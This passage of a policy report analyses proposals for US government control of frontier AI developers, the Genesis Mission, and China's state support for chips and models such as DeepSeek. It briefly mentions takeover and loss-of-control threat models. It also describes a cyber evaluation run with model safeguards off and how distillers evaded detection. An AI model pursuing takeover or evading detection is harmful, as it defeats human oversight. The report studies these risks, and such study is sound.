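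Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to save a failing company. The rule is useful, but it doesn't stop Congress from using other money to do so, and a later Congress could repeal it.

Ownership is probably not the main source of pressure on a government to rescue a company. The US government owned no part of General Motors before the rescue. It acted because jobs and suppliers depended on the company, and it received shares in return. The possible failure of a frontier developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts could cause similar alarm, whoever owned it. A small donated stake would add little to that pressure, but a 50% stake that supported household incomes would add a lot.

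### Foreign customers and innovation

Intel warned that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its business abroad, which brought in 76% of its revenue in 2024. Foreign governments might apply their subsidy rules to it, for instance. The risk may be greater for a model developer, because its customers send it confidential documents and computer code. A shareholder without votes or inside information could not see this material. If a federal commission chose some of the developer's directors, foreign customers such as a French bank would be harder to reassure, even if those directors never saw customers' files.

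Foreign customers already have reason to worry, because the US government made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to them for 18 days without owning any part of Anthropic. A passive government stake would probably damage their trust less than another such interruption.

The objection about innovation applies mainly to Sanders's plan. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that government directors would pursue political goals, that companies would compete for favour in Washington instead of for customers, and that having the same owner represented on every board would weaken competition. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but the ban would be hard to enforce because the government directors would all have the same goals.

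The revenue threshold would also hurt young companies. A company would owe the state half the value of its shares once its AI sales passed $200 million. Investors would anticipate this and pay less for its shares even while its sales were far below the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic could survive the tax better than their future challengers.

Sanders would not accept that slower development is a drawback in itself, because he wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down". People who think frontier developers are moving dangerously fast may see the delay as a benefit, while those worried about China catching up will see it as the bill's worst feature. A passive 5% stake would do little to ease the first concern or worsen the second.

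## Proposals for a national AI project, and the Genesis Mission

Since 2024 several people have proposed or predicted a national project in which the US government directs AI development, as it directed the Manhattan Project. This would give the government more control than a small stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, which would still leave the companies to decide which models to build. No such project existed by early December 2026. The nearest equivalent is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research and relies on companies for its general-purpose models.

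### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he compared the politics to early 2020, when American officials played down Covid for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars on it. He expected models to keep improving until one did something frightening, such as hacking critical systems by itself. Officials would then decide the technology was too dangerous to leave to startups.

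In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. He expected something like a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the state, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. The researchers would not necessarily become government employees. Companies would later sell civilian versions, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

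His main reason was that private companies could not stop China from stealing their models. He also thought superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that chief executives should not command it, just as they should not command nuclear missiles. Competing companies would find it hard to slow down if a new model looked dangerous, but a single project with a clear lead could delay its next training run for three months.

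Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has come true. Anthropic's Mythos was the kind of demonstration he described, and it changed policy in Washington within weeks. But the government responded with release reviews and a temporary export control, and the leading developers are still competitors. The forecast has not failed, because its date has not arrived, but there is no sign yet of the merger or the public money.

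### The commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a project of this kind. Its first recommendation was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report.

The commission wanted Congress to let agencies sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually approves money one year at a time, which is awkward for a company deciding whether to build a data centre. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which is reserved for a few top-priority programmes. A chipmaker with a DX-rated order must fill it before ordinary commercial ones.

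This would have been quite unlike the original Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the plants, because the commission mainly proposed to pay existing companies and give them priority. The recommendation included no budget and did not specify who would run the programme, and Congress has not created it. In its next annual report, the commission asked for a large quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

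### Soft nationalisation

Some researchers answered Aschenbrenner by arguing that the government would not need a national project. Security officials want specific kinds of control, such as knowing what a model can do, deciding who may use it and making sure that the armed forces have it. They can get each of these through contracts and rules. This gradual growth of state control without a takeover is called soft nationalisation.

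The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in June 2026, describes three stages that would come before a full takeover. The right-hand column compares these stages with events up to December.

| Stage | What the government gains | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports, knowledge of large computing clusters | Mostly in place, though largely voluntary |
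| Conditional permission | A say over when a model comes out and who may use it | Used on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, without a standing law |
| Operational integration | Classified versions, secure sites, priority access to computing power | Models run on classified networks, but the government has no general priority over companies' computers |
| Takeover | Ownership and command | Not begun |

According to The Cairo Review, four things could speed this up: a model with alarming new abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, or a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

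So far this account fits events better than Aschenbrenner's does. Its weakness is that almost any rule or contract can count as evidence for it. Banks and drug companies also report to the government, face inspections and need permission for some of what they sell, but few people would say the United States has nationalised them. Government control has also weakened at times. A federal court blocked most of the measures against Anthropic, and in November the Commerce Department formally repealed its unused export controls on model weights.

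### A partnership among allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with companies. The partners would begin with a pilot project and increase their investment if it went well. They would later bring in the remaining private projects and finally negotiate agreements with rival states. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

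The case for a joint project by democracies starts from the cost of training. If training compute kept growing at the rate of the past decade, a training run in 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Belfield concluded that only the very largest companies and richest states could afford that. A group of democracies would have more legitimacy than a company and would look less threatening than one state acting alone. Countries would join to get access to advanced chips.

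Investors have since weakened the argument from cost. OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as the kind of startup that Belfield thought could not raise such sums, together have computing commitments of about $1.6 trillion. The argument from legitimacy is as strong as before, but allies have more reason to doubt their partner, since the June export controls on Fable applied to British and Japanese citizens too. An ally would want a guarantee against such treatment before helping to pay for a shared model.

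### The security argument

Aschenbrenner thought the risk of theft was almost enough by itself to justify a government project. The argument goes like this:

1. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to develop it.
2. The protection a company needs depends on who is trying to steal them. The research organisation RAND uses five security levels, from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which could stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.
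3. In 2024 no company had reached level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, according to Belfield.
4. RAND estimated that year that level 5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies.
5. A company cannot supply that help itself. It has no spies to warn it of a planned attack and no secret records for checking its staff. If it spends heavily on protection that customers never notice, it may also fall behind a competitor that does not.

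*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews and consultations with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research, also concludes that one company cannot handle the threat from states alone. It recommends that agencies share classified warnings with developers, help vet their staff and pay for protection that developers have no commercial reason to buy. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and could profit from some of the advice. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias.

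The argument is strong as a case for government help, but weaker as a case for a merger. Agencies can pass on warnings and vet employees while the companies continue to compete. But Aschenbrenner wanted researchers to work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with limits on their freedom to leave, and he wanted guards around the data centres. Those conditions would be hard to combine with a business that serves hundreds of millions of people.

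A government project might not be secure either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, was nearly a copy of an American one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, but also warns that a national project would be difficult to secure.

A theft would matter more the further ahead the stolen model is. Competitors matched Mythos within about a month, and rivals can already copy part of a model's ability by training on its answers. Level 5 protection is worth its cost mainly if one developer gets so far ahead that others could catch up only by stealing the weights. Aschenbrenner expected such a lead, so people who doubt his forecast of AI progress have less reason to accept his security plan.

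### Cost, law and competence

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion (roughly $35 billion in today's money). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much in under three weeks. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright at their latest valuations would cost about $3.4 trillion, nearly half of annual federal spending, and the buyer would also take on their computing commitments.

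The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Cairo Review also raises problems of liability, intellectual property and competition law. Google and Microsoft would be especially hard to deal with, because their model developers are closely tied to the rest of the business.

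A joint venture would avoid most of the purchase price and some of the legal problems. Those who expect a national project also reply that a sufficiently frightened Congress would provide the money and change the law, as it did during Covid. That is plausible, but the proposal then depends on Congress becoming that frightened, which has not happened yet.

Aschenbrenner largely concedes the objection about government competence. In the first stage of American atomic research, Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 from the government, months late. The physicist Leo Szilard believed that official slowness delayed the bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner replies that startups would handle an emergency no better, and that company researchers would still do most of the work.

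*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions the comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project. It argues that most military technologies did not come from a single secret project, and that a state that wants to keep a technology from a rival should look for the step the rival can't reproduce. The software that turns a model into an agent is a poor candidate, since a few engineers at the author's startup built a good version in months. Chips are a better candidate, and the United States already controls them without nationalising Nvidia.

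### Concentration of power

A single project would give whoever controlled it the strongest AI in the country. Aschenbrenner worries more about private control than government control, and imagines a company's chief executive using superintelligence to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained American governments for a long time. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders.

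*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants it to be possible to halt frontier development worldwide. The paper rates the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as high under a US national project and medium under light regulation like today's. It rates the risk of misuse as lower under a national project, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models, and the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases.

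The dispute with the Pentagon supports their concern about power. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public statements. The company survived because it had other customers and could go to court. Researchers in a merged project could still go to court, but they would have no rival developer to join. Private control is also concentrated, since seven founders hold a majority of votes at Anthropic. But competition among several developers limits what any one of them can do, and a merger would remove that limit.

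### Sabotage by rivals

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If the United States openly set out to dominate the world with superintelligence, China would have to assume that it might succeed, and would probably try to stop it first. China could spy on the project, sabotage its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope that the threat alone would stop either side from racing.

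One reply is that bombing a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so China might not dare. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat, but it might only delay a project. It is also unclear what would provoke an attack, since models improve gradually and no single training run would show that its owner is about to dominate its rivals. A private race might provoke sabotage too. The Cairo Review warns that China could see every tie between a developer and the US government as part of a national security project, even if no such project exists.

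Barnett and Scher point out that this kind of deterrence needs security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see what developers are doing and interfere. That conflicts with the security argument. A project at RAND's level 5 would be hard to steal from, but a rival that could no longer see inside might assume the worst and attack early. Anyone designing a national project would have to decide whether theft or an early attack is the greater danger.

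### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which grew partly out of that project, runs it. But the mission's stated aim is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" (Department of Energy, 2025), and the order does not call for a race to AGI.

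Trump told the department to build a platform that connects its supercomputers and companies' cloud services to the government's scientific data. AI agents would use it to suggest hypotheses, run simulations and direct experiments in robotic laboratories, which would send back the results. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges for the platform and 270 days to show it working on one of them. The department chose 26 challenges, including fusion power and the supply of critical minerals, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*.

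#### Money and computers

The order itself provided no funding. By November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (FedScoop). It is unclear how much of the agencies' $5 billion is new. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, denies that his office is diverting money from other research, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

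Both chambers of Congress refused the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year. A Senate committee's draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much every two weeks on training, research and its own use of its models. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits the mission's impact, and he also wants a law that would protect the mission from a future president.

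The mission draws on the department's 17 national laboratories. Oak Ridge is adding two supercomputers, Discovery and Lux, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons is developing AI for classified work, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). In October 2025, Nvidia and Oracle announced a supercomputer with 100,000 advanced chips for Argonne National Laboratory. Even so, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the plan as dependent on companies' own AI supercomputers, and lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic as partners. The article was published on 27 February, the day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

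#### Results so far

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times its previous record, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), and chose 297 projects. In October it gave 12 of the more advanced projects a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several of the awards. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its experimental reactor, and a team in San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger so that models can learn from it. Teams usually keep the rights to their inventions, but the government may use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

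The department has also unveiled the platform, cleaned up hundreds of datasets for AI and agreed to a $1 billion partnership with Japan. This is mostly preparation for research rather than results, which is reasonable for projects the department began choosing in July. Even in ten years, it will be hard to tell whether the mission has met its main goal, because there is no accepted measure of scientific productivity.

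#### Whether Genesis trains frontier models

Genesis mainly uses frontier models built by companies, and the models it trains itself are specialised. Trump's order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", each trained on the data of one scientific field. A model trained on RNA structures may predict the shape of a new molecule better than any chatbot, but it cannot write software or plan a project. Researchers use the general models that companies contribute for those tasks. The classified work could include training a frontier model, but there is no public evidence that it does.

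The department might eventually have enough chips to try, but it would have to take them from hundreds of scientific projects and compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for staff. Gil has shown no sign of wanting this. He complained to FedScoop in February that people focus too much on the AI, and in *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he calls it "AI for something — for science, for engineering".

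| Plan | Who would build frontier models | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Developers merged into one national effort | Trillions of dollars | Forecast for 2027–28 |
| The commission's programme | Existing companies under government contracts | Not stated | Congress has not acted |
| Soft nationalisation | Private companies under growing state control | Mostly private | Partly under way |
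| Allied partnership | Companies and several governments together | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No pilot project |
| Genesis Mission | Companies, outside the programme | Over $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from companies | Running |

Genesis also differs from SEMATECH, in which the Pentagon helped to pay for chipmakers' research. In Genesis, AI companies help the government by giving it computing power and access to models. The companies may gain scientific customers and useful data, but they don't need the programme's money to keep developing frontier models.

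## China: state support for chips, private companies building models

China's government has spent heavily on chips for more than a decade, but private companies have paid for most of the country's language models. State investors first bought a stake in DeepSeek, the best-known developer, in June 2026, almost a year and a half after its R1 model shook stock markets. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably six to nine months behind the best American ones.

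### A different policy for each layer

In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for an "independent and controllable" AI industry, from hardware to software. Chang and colleagues found that officials pursue this goal quite differently across layers of the industry, mainly because foreign governments can cut off chips much more easily than code.

Chips get the most state money. Besides the national chip fund, many provinces and cities have their own funds. The results are mixed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent chip company, collapsed, but SMIC and the memory maker YMTC became China's leading manufacturers. Huawei coordinates much of the work and has had up to 70% of SMIC's capacity, which leaves other Chinese chip designers competing for the rest.

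The Chinese government leaves the development of software frameworks for building models mostly to Baidu and Huawei. Chinese developers still prefer two American frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Both are open source, so the US government would struggle to cut off access to them. A search of Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site backed by the industry ministry, found 684 results for Huawei's framework and more than 10,000 for each American one.

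CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips, is harder to replace. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, still crashed often in 2025, and developers who switched to Huawei chips had to rework their models.

Model developers get much less direct help than chipmakers. However, Chinese and American restrictions keep the leading foreign chatbots out of China. This protection doesn't appear in any budget, but it may be worth more to developers than the subsidies they receive.

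### What the state provides and what it controls

| Instrument | Size or terms | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund | 687 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) in three rounds, 2014–2024 | Chipmakers |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), launched in January 2025 | AI companies, including model developers |
| Computing vouchers | Usually 20–50% of a startup's computing costs | Small model developers |
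| Data centres and energy | Billions of yuan for computing hubs, plus subsidised electricity | Companies that run or rent computing power |

Shenzhen's voucher scheme, the most generous, is capped at 500 million yuan (about $75 million) a year for all companies together. In early 2026, Anthropic spent that much on training, research and its own use of its models in a little over two days. The vouchers can keep a small startup going but can't pay for a frontier model.

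The government also tries to create customers for AI models and chips. Its "AI Plus" initiative, which appeared in the prime minister's annual reports in 2024 and 2025, promotes AI in manufacturing, medicine, education and other fields. The full plan, published in August 2025, calls for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local governments began putting DeepSeek's models into their own systems in early 2025. Officials have reportedly told new data centres that receive state money to buy only Chinese chips.

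The state controls what models may output. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. Officials look mainly for forbidden political content, whereas American reviewers test for cyber abilities. Unlike the American reviews, registration is compulsory, so it is a licence.

Limits on what can leave China have become more important as its AI companies have succeeded. The country's export rules have covered some AI technologies since 2020. In January 2026, the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Some DeepSeek employees are reportedly under travel restrictions. Chang and colleagues took this as a sign that the Communist Party might tighten its control over a field it had left fairly open.

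### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, who also ran the investment fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it himself. The company had taken no outside money before April 2026, and Liang controlled 89.5% of it, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026).

#### The chips behind R1

DeepSeek reportedly had access to 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. It said it used only 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's slower chips for China, to train the model behind R1. Others estimate that DeepSeek had many more Nvidia chips, and members of the U.S. Congress began investigating possible smuggling.

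DeepSeek's engineers got more out of Nvidia's H800 chips by combining existing techniques. The DeepSeek-V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which saves a lot of computation. Because H800s exchange data slowly, the engineers also wrote their own software for communication between chips.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a much lower price, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day.

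#### The state before and after R1

Hangzhou's government supports local startups with money and other incentives, but Chang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as a company that succeeded with limited state support or connections. After releasing R1, it became more closely involved in national policy. It has helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers improve their products for running powerful models, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

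DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips. Running a model on these chips is easier than training one on them, and in 2025 DeepSeek had judged Huawei's best chip inadequate for training.

In May 2026 the national chip fund, which had never publicly backed a developer of language models, was negotiating to lead DeepSeek's first round of outside investment. But when the round closed in June, the state contributed little. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Liang contributed around $3 billion, and the national AI fund about $150 million, or 2% of the total.

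The AI fund got better terms than larger investors did. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that all the other investors had to invest through a partnership managed by Liang, without votes, and keep their money there for five years. They included Tencent, which invested ten times as much as the AI fund's $150 million. The AI fund bought its stake directly and kept its voting rights, though it can't outvote Liang.

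The state's share grew quickly after that. In October, DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, about 27% of it from state investors. The details come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. Across both rounds, the state's share was about 19%.

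#### Its position in late 2026

DeepSeek doubled the size of the October round while raising it, partly because chips had become so expensive. During the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most other countries. The B300 is one of the banned Blackwell chips. At the Chinese price, the whole round would buy about 44,000 of them, compared with more than 220,000 at prices elsewhere.

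DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised about $23 billion in total, enough to cover roughly two years of training and research at the rate Anthropic was spending in early 2026. DeepSeek can afford to compete for a while, but it gets less computing power for its money than an American rival would. The company also earns little. Its chatbot is free, and some investors have pressed it to find more ways of charging users.

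### How far behind the Chinese models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek had compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5. CAISI thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap.

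The UK's AI Security Institute gave a more favorable assessment. It estimated that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese startup Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

In July, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Chinese models look closest to the frontier just after a release, so a single week's ranking can mislead.

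Two later comparisons seem to contradict each other. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in early October Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead over China at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. He used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Later in the autumn, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47.

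Part of the difference is timing, since Fable 5.2 came out in November. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, including one that checks for invented facts. LiveBench probably understates the gap, because several models score above 80 on it, which leaves little room for their scores to differ.

The gap in cyber abilities is much larger. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws from the Chrome browser and measured how far it could get towards exploiting them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, which the testers ran with their safeguards off. The American models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company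 network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with any of these tests.

A fair estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese models are six to nine months behind the leading American ones. Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts Chinese models generally up to nine months behind. The gap may well be growing. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it can no longer rent enough advanced chips in other Asian countries.

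Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep describing China as catching up even though its models have consistently trailed. She thinks Americans mistake China's resources and ambitions for working models. The 2026 results mostly support her, although a lag of a few months can still worry officials who think a few months matter.

### Why Chinese companies give away their weights

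A company that publishes its model's weights doesn't need enough chips to serve every user, because others can run the model too. DeepSeek couldn't offer R1 on a large scale, but within weeks at least 18 platforms in China were running it. Although many of them gave slow or unfinished answers, DeepSeek became famous without paying for the platforms' computers.

Open weights also help with customers who distrust Chinese companies. A foreign business can run the model on its own servers, which keeps its data away from China, and can also modify it. The American company Cursor built its own coding model on a Chinese one and could charge much less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

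A company gives up less revenue by giving a model away if selling it would earn little. China has more than 1,100 language models and a fierce price war, and Lea thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Companies are often less willing to give away more valuable models, and many in China publish slightly older models while keeping their best ones closed.

The government has encouraged open-source software for years because it reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. Chinese developers have also benefited from models that others published, and several built early models on the design of Meta's Llama. Liang has promised investors that DeepSeek will keep publishing its models. State support for this is less certain, because the government wants to stop technology from leaving the country and may eventually object to companies publishing their best work.

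### The dispute over copying

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. In April the White House accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

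The most detailed accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The agencies said developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams and sent requests by many routes to avoid detection. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the practice.

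China's commerce ministry called the US claims of "malicious" distillation groundless. It said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that in July Beijing had accused American developers of training on Chinese models.

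The American complaint is about using false accounts to copy a competitor's model against its terms. The ministry doesn't address this complaint, though it is right that distillation is common, since companies routinely use it to make small versions of their own models. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation for their gains.

It is much harder to tell how far copying explains Chinese progress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured copying's role in China's industry as a whole. The weakness of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in cyber work is some evidence that copying matters, because American companies block many dangerous cyber requests, which leaves rivals fewer answers to copy. But Moonshot could also have had too little computing power or worked harder on other skills.

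A company that copies other models still has to pretrain a base model, and Chinese developers also do research of their own. DeepSeek's savings in computing power came from engineering that it described in public papers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", but that is true of companies that only copy.

Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and in November the US government tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

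### How much the state contributed

DeepSeek is good evidence that a strong model developer can arise with little direct state funding. It built R1 with a private investor's money and American chips. The national chip fund was a decade old by then but contributed almost nothing to R1, because Huawei's chips weren't good enough for training. Chang and colleagues conclude more generally that efforts to make AI companies serve nationalist goals rarely succeed.

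The state made a larger contribution indirectly, by funding the universities that trained AI researchers. Most of DeepSeek's staff studied in China. In 2022 a quarter of the world's elite AI researchers had first degrees from Chinese universities, and 28% of this group were working in China, up from 11% three years earlier. But the state would have provided much of this university funding without any AI policy.

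Cheap electricity mattered less while developers could get efficient Nvidia chips, but it becomes more useful as they turn to Huawei, whose large systems can rival Nvidia's by using more chips and more power. However, China has wasted some of its investment in infrastructure: by one estimate, up to 80% of newly built computing capacity is unused.

Private enterprise explains China's model development up to 2025 better than state support does, but the case for state support is getting stronger. DeepSeek now needs Huawei's chips, SMIC's factories and tens of billions of yuan from state investors. State support for model development itself is recent, and it followed the companies' success rather than causing it. Judged by sustained state action, China's chip industry has been strategic since at least 2014, while model development began to qualify only with the AI fund of 2025.

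Both accounts understate the contribution of the United States, which supplied Nvidia's chips, published research, open software and probably some of the training data. A country without these couldn't expect to match DeepSeek's results just by copying China's policies.

### The autumn talks with the United States

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, about two weeks after the American agencies published their accusations. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on risks and benefits in November. Most governments have no AI department, so without such a channel it may be unclear whom to call in an emergency.

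The agreement did not address the main dispute, which is over advanced chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the chips the "crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

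Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on chip rental took effect. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). President Biden and Xi had made a similar commitment in 2024, limited to nuclear weapons. The new commitment is broader but vague, since a person who approves a model's plan in seconds would count as involved. Outsiders would also find it almost impossible to check.

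In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI but reported no major breakthrough. Its commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures over the chip limits. China's strongest option is to restrict rare earth exports again, but that would end a trade truce that expires in January and that both governments want. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who advises Beijing to hold off and keep negotiating until the leaders meet again in Miami in December.

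## National language models in India, South Korea, Europe and the Gulf

Several governments outside the United States and China support language models that are clearly weaker than those their citizens can pay to use. They call this sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity a state can use without depending on foreign companies or governments. South Korea has come closest to the frontier, but its best model was still well behind the leading American one in August 2026.

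### Reasons to pay for a weaker model

The best-known reason for building national language models is the fear that the US government might cut off access to American ones. Governments have three other reasons, which would hold even if access were guaranteed.

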